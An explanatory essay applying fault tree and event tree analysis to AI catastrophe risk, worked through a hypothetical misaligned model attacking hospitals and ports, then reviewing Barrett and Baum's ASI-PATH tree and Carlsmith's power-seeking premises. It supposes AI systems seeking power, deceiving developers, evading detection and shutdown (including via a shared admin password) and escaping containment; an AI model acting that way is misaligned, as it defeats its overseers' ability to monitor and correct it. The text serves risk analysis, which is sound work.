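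The choice of top event is not always obvious. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* gives the example of a lawnmower manufacturer, who might first think of injury to the operator. The manufacturer might also worry about lawsuits if a blade flew off and killed a passer-by, and the most useful top event might be the loss of the nut that holds the blade on.

The analyst then asks for the *immediate, necessary and sufficient* causes of the top event. "Immediate" means going back only one step at a time. Vesely and colleagues explain why using the example of a device that fails to pass on a signal. An analyst who jumps to "the device received no signal" overlooks the possibility that it received one but was broken.

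In the AI example, either the model attacks on its own while the company is running it, or a thief attacks with a stolen copy. The analyst joins these two events to the top event with an OR gate, which means that at least one of them has to occur. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to occur. Boeing's rule is to use OR if an event would cause the next higher event by itself. Otherwise, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient and joins those events with AND.

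Vesely and colleagues point out that each event below an OR gate is a more specific description of the event above it, not a cause of it. For example, "a thief attacks with a stolen copy" is one version of "the model carries out an attack". The events below an AND gate together cause the event above.

The analyst asks the same question about each new event until the tree is finished:

- T: The attack shuts down hospitals and ports (OR)
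  - G1: The model attacks on its own and the company doesn't stop it (AND)
    - C
    - M
    - G2: Both safeguards fail (AND)
      - D
      - S
  - G3: A thief attacks with a stolen copy (AND)
    - C
    - W
    - H

The single letters stand for basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

| Basic event | Meaning | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| C | The model has the dangerous capability to carry out such an attack | 0.5 |
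| M | The model has a misaligned goal that leads it to attack | 0.1 |
| D | Detection fails, so the company misses the model's preparations | 0.1 |
| S | Shutdown fails once the attack has begun | 0.1 |
| W | A thief steals the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy | 0.02 |
| H | The thief intends this kind of harm | 0.05 |

Some of these are events and others are lasting conditions, but a fault tree treats both the same way. Some can occur only if others have. There can be no thief with harmful intentions unless there is a thief, so 0.05 is the probability of H given that W has occurred.

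D and S are under an AND gate because either safeguard would be enough. If the company detected the preparations, it would withdraw the model. If it missed them, the attack itself would alert the company, which would then try an emergency shutdown. Neither safeguard appears under G3, because the company can't monitor or shut down a copy running on a thief's computers.

The analyst could go further and ask, for example, which training methods lead to M. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts more often make trees too deep than too shallow. They recommend stopping at a level for which data exist, provided that the tree is deep enough to show when two parts depend on the same thing. An analyst who lists all of the hundred or more parts in a valve may lose sight of the valve itself and have no data on most of the parts. Analysts use a diamond to mark an event that they leave undeveloped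 because it matters too little or because they lack information. In a tree for AI, an analyst who acknowledges how little is known about M might well mark it with a diamond.

### Minimal cut sets and minimal path sets

Boolean algebra, the algebra of statements that are either true or false, can turn the tree into a list of combinations. A plus sign means "or", and writing letters side by side means "and". Each gate becomes an equation:

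T = G1 + G3

G1 = C M G2

G2 = D S

G3 = C W H

Substituting the lower equations into the higher ones gives

T = CMDS + CWH

which is the same as T = C(MDS + WH).

The two terms, {C, M, D, S} and {C, W, H}, are the minimal cut sets. Each is a set of basic events that together produce the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. For example, if detection works, the remaining events C, M and S are not enough to produce the top event.

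Two rules of the algebra remove redundancy. Repeating an event adds nothing, so CC = C. If a combination is already enough, any longer combination that contains it is unnecessary, so CWH + CWHM = CWH. Engineers call this second rule absorption. It would apply if a colleague added a branch for a thief whose stolen copy was also misaligned. That case is possible, but it isn't a new minimal cut set, because the thief could carry out the attack without the misalignment.

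Two engineers who study the same system may draw trees that look different, but if the trees express the same logic, they have the same minimal cut sets. This holds only if each event has the same name wherever it appears. If the analyst had called the capability C₁ in one branch and C₂ in the other, the cut sets would not show that both routes depend on one condition.

The reduction is easy to do by hand here, but the number of cut sets grows quickly. Vesely and colleagues work through a tree for a pressure tank with a pump and some switches, which has 5 single-event cut sets and 24 with two events. A single-event cut set is particularly worrying because one failure is enough to cause the top event.

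To find out how to prevent the top event, the analyst takes the opposite of the whole equation. A prime means "does not occur". Every "and" becomes "or", and every "or" becomes "and":

T′ = C′ + (M′ + D′ + S′)(W′ + H′)

Multiplying out gives seven minimal path sets, each a smallest set of basic events whose joint prevention guarantees that T does not occur. One contains only C. The other six combine one event from {M, D, S} with one from {W, H}:

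{C}, {M, W}, {M, H}, {D, W}, {D, H}, {S, W}, {S, H}

The company can therefore prevent the disaster by never building a model with the dangerous capability. If it does build one, it needs both detection to block the model's own attack and security to block theft, because even perfect protection against one leaves the other possible.

### Necessary and sufficient relative to the tree

The minimal cut sets are the smallest sufficient sets in Mackie's formula, so each event in them is an INUS condition unless it is necessary for the top event or sufficient by itself. C is necessary because it belongs to every cut set, but M is not necessary because a thief can cause the disaster with a well-behaved model.

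These conclusions hold only for the tree as drawn. Vesely and colleagues warn that a tree contains only the faults that the analyst considers most credible. Suppose someone points out that skilled hackers could use a much weaker model for part of the attack and do the rest themselves. If the analyst counts this as an attack by the model, it belongs in the tree as a new branch without C. C is then no longer necessary, and preventing it no longer guarantees safety, even though the model has not changed.

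If a fault tree omits a route to the harm, a condition may look necessary when it isn't, but the existing cut sets are still sufficient. Omitting an obstacle doesn't affect which conditions are necessary, but it can make a cut set look sufficient when it isn't. For example, if most hospitals could switch to paper records and keep working, {C, W, H} would not be sufficient, because the attack would also have to defeat that backup. The analyst would need to add the backup's failure under an AND gate.

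Whether a cut set is sufficient also depends on a convention that Vesely and colleagues call the "No Miracles" rule. If a component's normal operation would help the fault spread, the analyst assumes that the component operates normally. For example, the analyst does not count on a chance power cut hitting the thief's computers just before the attack.

### Adding probabilities

A fault tree doesn't need numbers, but an analyst who has them can estimate the probability of the top event. If the events in a cut set are independent, their probabilities multiply:

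P(CMDS) = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

P(CWH) = 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005

Analysts often roughly judge a cut set's importance by its number of events, since each additional event usually makes the combination less likely. Here the four-event set is exactly as likely as the three-event set, so counting events would have been misleading.

The *rare-event approximation* adds the probabilities of the cut sets, which gives 0.001 for the top event. This is slightly too high because it counts twice the case in which both cut sets are complete. All six events occur in that case, with probability 0.5 × 0.1³ × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0000005, so the exact answer is 0.0009995. Multiplying the two cut-set probabilities would give the wrong probability for this overlap, because C belongs to both sets and its probability would be counted twice.

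Analysts use the approximation because exact answers can require too much calculation. Andrews and Lunt describe a tree with 100,000 minimal cut sets. Correcting for every pair of cut sets that might occur together would take about 5 billion terms, and correcting for every group of three would take about 170 trillion more.

The approximation is poor when the events are likely. If M, D, S, W and H each had a probability of 0.9, the cut sets would have probabilities of about 0.36 and 0.41, which add up to 0.77. But the disaster can't happen without C, which has a probability of 0.5, so the true probability can't be higher than that. The exact answer is about 0.47. An analyst who thinks several conditions for an AI catastrophe are more likely than not should therefore avoid adding up the probabilities of cut sets.

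Using the wrong gate can cause a larger error than a rough approximation. Suppose the company could start the shutdown only after its monitoring had raised the alarm. The attack would then succeed if *either* safeguard failed, which has a probability of 0.19 instead of 0.01. The probability of the disaster would rise from 0.001 to about 0.01, even though the probability of each basic event stayed the same.

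For some basic events, the probability depends on how often someone checks. An emergency shutdown may break without anyone noticing, because the company hardly ever uses it. Vesely and colleagues give a simple formula for such hidden faults. If failures occur at a constant rate and each test would find any fault, the average probability that the equipment is broken is roughly

(failure rate × time between tests) / 2

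If the shutdown system breaks once every five years on average and the company tests it once a year, the formula gives 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1, the value used for S. With monthly tests, the result falls to about 0.008. The formula assumes that repairs take very little time and that testing doesn't damage anything.

Vesely and colleagues care about the order of magnitude of the failure rates in a fault tree. They write that extreme precision isn't required and that nobody would believe it anyway. They could draw on the Reactor Safety Study's tables of failure rates for pumps, valves and relays, which included ranges of uncertainty, but an analyst has no comparable table for misaligned goals.

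### When safeguards fail together

The calculation so far assumes that D and S are independent. This assumption matters most at an AND gate, where the safeguards are supposed to back each other up. If S failed whenever D did, the probability of both failing would be 0.1, ten times the 0.01 that multiplying their failure probabilities gives.

A common cause is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose that a single administrator password controls both the monitoring system and the emergency shutdown, and that the model obtains it. Call this event K. Detection can now fail for reasons of its own, D₁, or because of K, and shutdown can fail for its own reasons, S₁, or because of K. The joint failure becomes

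DS = (D₁ + K)(S₁ + K)

= D₁S₁ + D₁K + KS₁ + KK

= D₁S₁ + K

The last step uses both rules for removing redundancy. The old cut set {C, M, D, S} becomes {C, M, D₁, S₁}, and a new cut set, {C, M, K}, appears. The new set is shorter because one stolen password can have the same effect as two separate failures.

Often nobody knows exactly what the common cause would be. Engineers can then use the *beta-factor model*, in which β is the fraction of each component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each safeguard fails with probability q, the shared cause has probability βq and each safeguard fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)q. The probability that both fail is then approximately

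βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09², or about 0.018. With β = 0.5 it is 0.05 + 0.05², or about 0.05. The probability of the disaster rises from 0.001 to about 0.0014 in the first case and about 0.0031 in the second.

Adding the second safeguard cuts the probability of an unstopped attack from 0.1 to 0.01 if the two fail independently, but only to about 0.05 if half their failures are shared. In the second case, the company might do better to separate the two systems than to add another that uses the same password.

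The effect is larger when components are more reliable. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three components that each fail once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, all three components fail together once in a billion times. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the components fail together about once in 100,000 times, or 10,000 times as often.

Their examples of shared causes include a common design flaw, the same installation mistake, and a harsh environment such as vibration or radiation. They advise analysts to give a known common cause its own event in the tree and to reserve β for unlisted causes. Counting the same password both as an event and in β would exaggerate the risk.

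To find vulnerable combinations, Vesely and colleagues suggest labelling each basic event with features such as its manufacturer, location and maintenance crew. A computer can then search for cut sets whose events all share a feature. An analyst of AI safeguards could use labels such as the team that built them, the computers they run on and the AI model they rely on. If the company used copies of the same model both to monitor the system and to carry out the shutdown, the search would flag D and S as events that one flaw could cause.

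A shared feature shows only that a common failure is possible. Analysts must still judge which cases need action, and Vesely and colleagues describe this final step as the hardest and slowest. Estimating β also requires records of past failures. Engineers can count how many past pump failures affected several pumps at once, but a company with two newly built AI safeguards has no such records.

### Which event matters most

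An *importance measure* ranks basic events by how much they contribute to the top event. The ranking depends on how the analyst defines "contribute".

The *Birnbaum measure* of a basic event is the probability of the top event when the basic event is certain, minus its probability when the basic event is impossible. The disaster has a probability of about 0.002 if C is certain and 0 if C is impossible, so the Birnbaum importance of C is about 0.002. If D is certain, the disaster's probability is 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.001) = 0.0055. If D is impossible, only the thief's route remains, with a probability of 0.0005, so the importance of D is 0.005.

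The *Fussell-Vesely measure* of an event's importance is the probability that at least one cut set containing the event is complete, divided by the probability of the top event. C belongs to both cut sets, so its importance is 1. D belongs to one, so its importance is 0.0005 / 0.001, or 0.5.

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1 |
| M | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
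| D | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| S | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| W | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

C is the only necessary condition, yet it ranks first on one measure and last on the other. The Fussell-Vesely measure is roughly the share of the present risk that would disappear if an event became impossible, which is all of it for C and half for D.

The Birnbaum measure shows how much the risk changes for a given change in an event's probability. If the probability of D rose by 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, the risk would rise by 0.0005. The same increase for C, from 0.5 to 0.6, would add only 0.0002. The theft of the weights has the highest Birnbaum importance because very little else has to go wrong for a theft to lead to the disaster. It contributes no more to the present risk than D does, but only because it is unlikely, and its contribution would grow quickly if a company relaxed its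 security.

A company might therefore start with the Fussell-Vesely column to decide what to fix, and with the Birnbaum column to decide which protections it can't safely weaken. Neither column includes cost. Removing C would eliminate the risk, but customers might be paying for that capability.

Andrews and Lunt also describe a *structural* measure that requires no probabilities. The analyst lists every combination of the other basic events and counts those in which the event in question makes the difference between safety and disaster. With six basic events, the other five have 32 combinations. C makes the difference in 11 of them and D in 3. The measure treats all combinations as equally likely, which is seldom realistic, but it can still be useful when nobody has credible probabilities.

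### Event trees and bow-tie diagrams

A fault tree works backwards from one outcome to its causes, while an *event tree* works forwards from one initiating event to its possible outcomes. The NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), the first appendix to the Reactor Safety Study, applied event trees to accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. The tree branches at each stage according to whether a safety system works or fails.

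In the AI example, the initiating event could be "a model with the dangerous capability and a misaligned goal begins to prepare an attack". Its probability is that of C and M together, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If D and S are independent, the tree has three outcomes:

- Detection works, and the company withdraws the model before it attacks. Probability: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.
- Detection fails but shutdown works, and the attack causes limited damage. Probability: 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045.
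- Both fail, and the attack shuts down hospitals and ports. Probability: 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005.

The last outcome is the cut set {C, M, D, S} again. The event tree also includes the interrupted attack, which the fault tree leaves out because it isn't the top event. On these numbers, the company would be nine times as likely to experience an interrupted attack as a catastrophic one, which is useful to know for anyone who hopes to learn from near misses.

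The order of the branches makes dependence easier to handle. The probability at each division is conditional on everything that has already happened, so the analyst has to estimate how likely the shutdown is to fail *given that detection has failed*. With β = 0.5, that probability is about 0.5 instead of 0.1.

Analysts often use the two diagrams together. An event tree shows the sequence, and a separate fault tree for each safety system shows how that system could fail. The *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual* (Russell, Atwood and colleagues, 1993) describes NRC software that combines the fault trees for several systems into a single tree for a whole accident sequence, in which some systems fail and others work.

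A *bow-tie diagram* joins a fault tree and an event tree at a single central event, with the causes on the left and the possible consequences on the right. Safeguards on the left prevent the central event, while those on the right limit the harm after it has happened. The layout makes it easy to see whether a company has put all its effort into prevention and has no plan if prevention fails.

Suppose the central event is "the model begins an attack on hospital and port systems". On the left, this happens if a capable model is misaligned and detection fails, or if someone who intends harm steals one. The probability is about 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.05), or 0.0055. On the right is the emergency shutdown, which fails one time in ten. An analyst might multiply 0.0055 by 0.1 and conclude that the disaster has a probability of 0.00055.

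The correct answer is still 0.001, because the shutdown works only on a model that the company is running, not on a stolen copy. The analyst treated every attack as the same central event, so the diagram lost track of how each attack began and counted the shutdown as effective against attacks that use a stolen copy. To fix this, the analyst can draw a separate bow-tie for each kind of attack or divide the right-hand side according to who is running the model.

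## AI catastrophe as a fault tree and as a chain of premises

Researchers have applied this logic to AI catastrophe in two main forms. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote out a chain of six premises and gave each one a probability.

### The ASI-PATH model

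An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The pathway starts with a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. Each version builds a more intelligent one, a process called takeoff, until an ASI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world. The top event occurs if the ASI uses this power to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to an ASI is not a catastrophe in itself.

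Six conditions must all hold for the top event to occur. The first three give the ASI its power, and the others lead it to use that power harmfully.

1. Takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

Some of these conditions are more useful to know about than others. Nick Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage. If so, condition 6 holds whenever the ASI has that advantage, and nobody can prevent the catastrophe by working on condition 6. Condition 5 is more disputed. Some researchers expect sufficiently intelligent minds to become cooperative, while others argue that even an AI that aims to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better.

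All six conditions are necessary for this top event, partly because it is so specific. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that other kinds of AI could also cause great harm.

OR gates appear further down the tree. People might create a seed AI by designing something new or by emulating a whole human brain. New designs include an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, a specialist in AI research that is worse than people at most other things, and a system based on only part of the brain. Whole brain emulation has an AND gate beneath it, because people would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and then simulate it.

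Most of the OR gates also have an "other" branch for routes that nobody has identified. This keeps the logic complete, since an unexpected design still counts as a seed AI. But analysts can't monitor or collect data on routes they haven't identified.

The tree also has five interventions, attached by arrows to the events they might affect.

| Intervention | How it would work | Where it acts in the tree |
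|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Steer or stop risky research projects | Each route to a seed AI, and the creation of an ASI without containment |
| Safety research | Funding and professional norms encourage more of it | Attempts to make the AI's goals safe |
| Human enhancement | People keep up with the AI, for example through brain-computer interfaces | Limits on a slow takeoff |
| Confinement | Built-in restrictions keep the AI from affecting the world | The ASI's escape |
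| Enforcement | Other AIs stop it from gaining a decisive advantage | The ASI's escape |

The arrows come from influence diagrams, which show how a decision changes the chance of an event. Each event has its own arrow because an intervention may work better on some events than on others. A review board might easily spot a large project to copy parts of the brain, but have little influence over an AI that emerged from existing computer networks. An intervention that helps with one event can also do harm elsewhere in the tree. Enhanced humans might be better at containing an ASI and also better at building an unsafe one.

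Barrett and Baum did not put probabilities on any part of their fault tree. They thought doing so rigorously would take much more research, and offered the tree as a guide to what to monitor and where to intervene.

### When nobody knows which gate to draw

Condition 4, the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe, was the hardest to analyse. In one version of this branch, Barrett and Baum listed five safety measures. People could build four of them into the seed AI before takeoff: safe goals, goals that survive self-improvement, openness to further training, and any other built-in measure. The fifth covered measures taken during takeoff, such as rewarding and punishing the AI as it learned.

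Nobody knew whether one of these measures would be enough or all of them would be needed. An AI that is open to training might not need safe goals at the start, because people could correct them later. But safe goals might be useless without stability, since they could change during takeoff. Barrett and Baum therefore drew two gates labelled "AND/OR?". One joins the four built-in measures, and the other joins that group to the measures taken during takeoff.

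The gate labels are easy to misread because the tree traces failures. Under an AND gate, any one working measure would keep the AI safe, while under an OR gate all of them must work.

Let G, S, O and X be the failure of safe goals, stability, openness and other built-in measures, respectively, and let D be the failure of measures during takeoff. The two uncertain gates have four possible readings. The probabilities in the table are illustrative and based on each measure failing independently with probability 0.5.

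| Built-in group and takeoff measures | Four built-in measures | Minimal cut sets for condition 4 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | {G, S, O, X, D} | 0.03 |
| AND | OR | {G, D}, {S, D}, {O, D}, {X, D} | 0.47 |
| OR | AND | {D}, {G, S, O, X} | 0.53 |
| OR | OR | {G}, {S}, {O}, {X}, {D} | 0.97 |

In the full tree, each cut set would also have to include events that satisfy the other five conditions.

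The probability of failure ranges from 3% to 97%, even though the probability for each measure is the same in every row. Better estimates of how often each measure fails would not show which row is right. What a developer should do also depends on which row is right. In the first row, perfecting any one measure is enough, so it makes sense to concentrate on the most promising one. In the last row, even if a developer perfects four measures, the AI is still unsafe if the fifth fails.

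Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each reading. If each reading gets a probability of 0.25, the overall probability of failure is 0.5. That average may be a reasonable basis for a bet, but it doesn't show that the answer depends almost entirely on an unsolved technical question.

### "Or" and "and" in the containment branch

The containment branch has a similar ambiguity, which Barrett and Baum did not point out. They define containment as any measure that stops an AI from leading to an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage. Its two layers are takeoff limits, which keep an AI from becoming superintelligent, and superintelligence containment, which restrains an ASI that already exists.

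Their text first states that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails. The next sentence, introduced by "in other words", states that an ASI gains the advantage if a seed AI takes off *and* people fail to contain the result. If L is the failure of takeoff limits and E is the failure of superintelligence containment, the first sentence describes an OR gate with two cut sets, {L} and {E}, and the second describes an AND gate with one, {L, E}.

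The AND gate fits their definition better. L is not sufficient for containment to fail, because an AI could become superintelligent and still be confined. E can't happen without L, since an ASI has to exist before it can escape.

Suppose takeoff limits fail with probability 0.5, and that once they have failed, superintelligence containment fails with probability 0.2. An AND gate gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An OR gate gives 0.5, because containment fails only in cases where takeoff limits have also failed. Under the OR gate, confinement and enforcement would make no difference to the risk, which would be odd in a model that includes both as ways to reduce it.

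A reader of a long argument might easily miss the change from "or" to "and". Writing out the cut sets exposes it, because someone then has to ask whether each set would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied a broader route to catastrophe that doesn't depend on an AI rapidly improving itself. He focused on "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans, and are strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, and understands what it could gain by acquiring power over people. Carlsmith argues that a system with the wrong goals may seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

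As in an event tree, each probability below is conditional on the earlier premises.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
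| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

In a fault tree, this would be one AND gate with six events below it.

The two 40% estimates have the largest effect on the total. For premise 3, Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but was less sure this was true of alignment good enough for the situations a system would meet. A system might deceive its developers about its goals, but they would probably be looking for this, and fear of lawsuits or regulation would make them less willing to deploy a system they doubted. For premise 5, Carlsmith noted that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas. Damage on that scale is far less severe than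 disempowering everyone, and it might lead to recalls, new laws or international bans.

Carlsmith described the numbers as unstable. Low and high estimates for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations seemed most prominent.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Progress in AI, acting through premises 1 and 2, can explain at most part of the increase, because even if both premises were certain, the other four probabilities would give 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9%. Carlsmith must also have judged the later premises more likely or given more weight to routes outside the chain.

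The two models have different necessary conditions. A seed AI is necessary in ASI-PATH, but the catastrophe Carlsmith describes could happen without one. Carlsmith's chain requires people to deploy a dangerous system, whereas in ASI-PATH an AI might escape before anyone deploys it.

### A map of disagreements

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project drew a larger diagram of the disputes behind such arguments. Its nodes are mostly contested hypotheses, such as whether advanced AI will act as an agent with goals. An arrow from one node to another means that the answer to the first should affect someone's estimate of the second. Unlike a line in a fault tree, an arrow doesn't have to represent a cause.

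The project later turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of AI safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review the report. The reviewers' overall probabilities varied enormously, with a median of 9.15%. Two people can use the model to find the premise on which they differ most, which is more useful than knowing that one of them believes 1% and the other 50%. The model is less helpful when people reject the premises, and a few reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's breakdown.

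### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this way of estimating probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains the objection with a political forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which implied at most about a 2% chance overall.

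Trump won the nomination, but unlikely things sometimes happen, so his win alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Prediction markets from late March 2016 are better evidence. Trump had passed four stages by then, and Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but the markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

Arbital gives several reasons why such estimates come out too low. People fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened. They treat stages as necessary when there are ways around them, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. They also prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so dividing an event into more stages can make it look unlikely.

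The failure to update is easiest to see when all the stages depend on one hidden factor. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and the probability of each depends on whether governments and companies are competent. Each goes wrong with probability 0.9 if they are incompetent and 0.1 if they are competent, and the two cases are equally likely.

Considered alone, each failure has a 50% chance of happening. Multiplying six of these probabilities, as if the failures were independent, gives 1 in 64, or 1.6%. The correct answer is almost exactly 0.5 × 0.9⁶, the 50% chance of incompetence times the 90% chance of each failure given incompetence. This is 27%, about 17 times as high. After one failure, incompetence is the more likely explanation, so the probability of a second is 82%. Given the earlier failures, the probability is 89% for the third and about 90% for each of the rest.

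Multiplication is still the right method if these conditional probabilities are used. The mistake is to keep answering 50% at every stage.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, made this criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain at each of n stages will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them.

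Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a version with only three premises. Its probabilities were 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This agreement is weak reassurance, since Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent. Soares's own estimates for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he then made quick estimates for the six premises, the product fell to 69%, which he took as a sign that he had committed the fallacy himself.

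But the number of stages explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%, because both figures come from the same three premises. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about the world, particularly about how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a misaligned system.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen. For example, the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny. If a hidden factor links the stages, the analyst can add it as a separate premise. Carlsmith named rapid takeoff and general incompetence as possible factors, but saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on how soon advanced AI arrives.

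Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky had accused of the fallacy, also defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016). His estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work had already used conditional probabilities, and he could find no other likely route to revival. He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But those businesses can measure the rate at each step, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe.

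### What one omitted route can do

Even if every conditional probability is correct, their product is the probability of only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith recognised that this makes the product a lower bound, and suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

One such route, which Carlsmith mentions in reply to Soares, is that alignment turns out to be easy but people get it wrong anyway. In the chain, premises 1 and 2 both hold with probability 52%, and premise 3 then fails with probability 60%. This leaves a 31% chance that people have strong incentives to build APS systems and that aligning them is not especially hard, and the chain includes no risk from these cases.

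Suppose that carelessness leads to catastrophe in 10% of them. The omitted route then has a probability of 3.1%. Because premise 3 is true on the original route and false on this one, the two can't both occur, and their probabilities add up:

5.1% + 3.1% ≈ 8.3%, after rounding

One omission has left out more than a third of the risk. Carelessness would have to cause a catastrophe in about 16% of these cases to double Carlsmith's original total.

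The extra route could affect policy more than it affects the total. In the original chain, research that made premise 3 false would reduce the risk to zero. With the extra route, a risk of 52% × 10%, or 5.2%, would remain. The research would still be worth doing, but people would also need some protection against carelessness.

An analysis can also miss routes within a single premise. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. In a fault tree, these advantages would sit under an OR gate. Someone who considers only speed will underestimate the probability of the event above the gate.

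Listing routes can instead make catastrophe seem too likely, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a modest-sounding 10% probability, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the correct figure for each is 2%, the total should be 18%. Counting versions of the same route separately makes the error worse, and a fault tree would remove these duplicates by absorption.

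### Which outcome needs everything to go right

Soares thinks Carlsmith's chain should list the conditions for survival rather than for catastrophe. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022), he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He calls ruin "disjunctive" because any one of many failures would be enough to cause it. He argues that people will survive only if researchers solve alignment in time, the leading organisations recognise a real solution and use it, and the wider world lets them.

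Soares accepts that this argument can commit the same fallacy in reverse. A society that meets one requirement for survival is more likely to meet the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He also accepts that some requirements can substitute for others, as when very good technical work makes up for poor coordination. He replies that the factor linking the requirements is humanity's general competence, which he rates poorly, citing the US government's response to COVID-19.

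In a comment on Soares's post, titotal pointed out that the argument rests on an unstated premise, that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity, which titotal considers unlikely. If people could usually stop such an AI, failing to align it would not be sufficient for ruin, and the list of things that must go right would be too long.

Whether an analyst starts from catastrophe or from survival makes no logical difference, since Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe is also a 95% chance of avoiding it. But the choice affects what the analyst omits, because people who list the requirements for one outcome tend to overlook other ways it could happen.

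It can also distort how a range of opinions looks. Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent conditions, and an analyst thinks 0.1 and 0.9 are equally plausible estimates for each. The four possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their mean is 0.25, the same as if both estimates had been 0.5, but their median is 0.09. If survival needed two such conditions instead, the median chance of survival would be 0.09. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows this effect in Carlsmith's argument, where widening the uncertainty around each premise lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75%. The drop is misleading because a decision-maker needs the mean, which barely changes.

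Soares suggests writing out both lists and trying to reconcile them. He gives an example, stressing that the numbers are not his own, in which survival until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that people might survive without all three, for instance if AI arrives sooner but alignment is easy. The 22.5% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of survival, just as 5.1% is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

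Together the two lists account for less than 28% of the probability. The remaining probability, more than 72%, belongs to cases that lack at least one condition for catastrophe and at least one condition for survival, such as a careless company with a system that is easy to align. Soares expects most of these cases to end badly, while Carlsmith expects most to end well, so choosing between their estimates requires examining these cases directly.

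## Which conditions have been called necessary for AI catastrophe

Carlsmith's premises are necessary only for the route to catastrophe that he describes. Other researchers have claimed that certain conditions are necessary for any AI catastrophe. One credible counterexample would refute such a claim.

### RAND's four requirements for extinction

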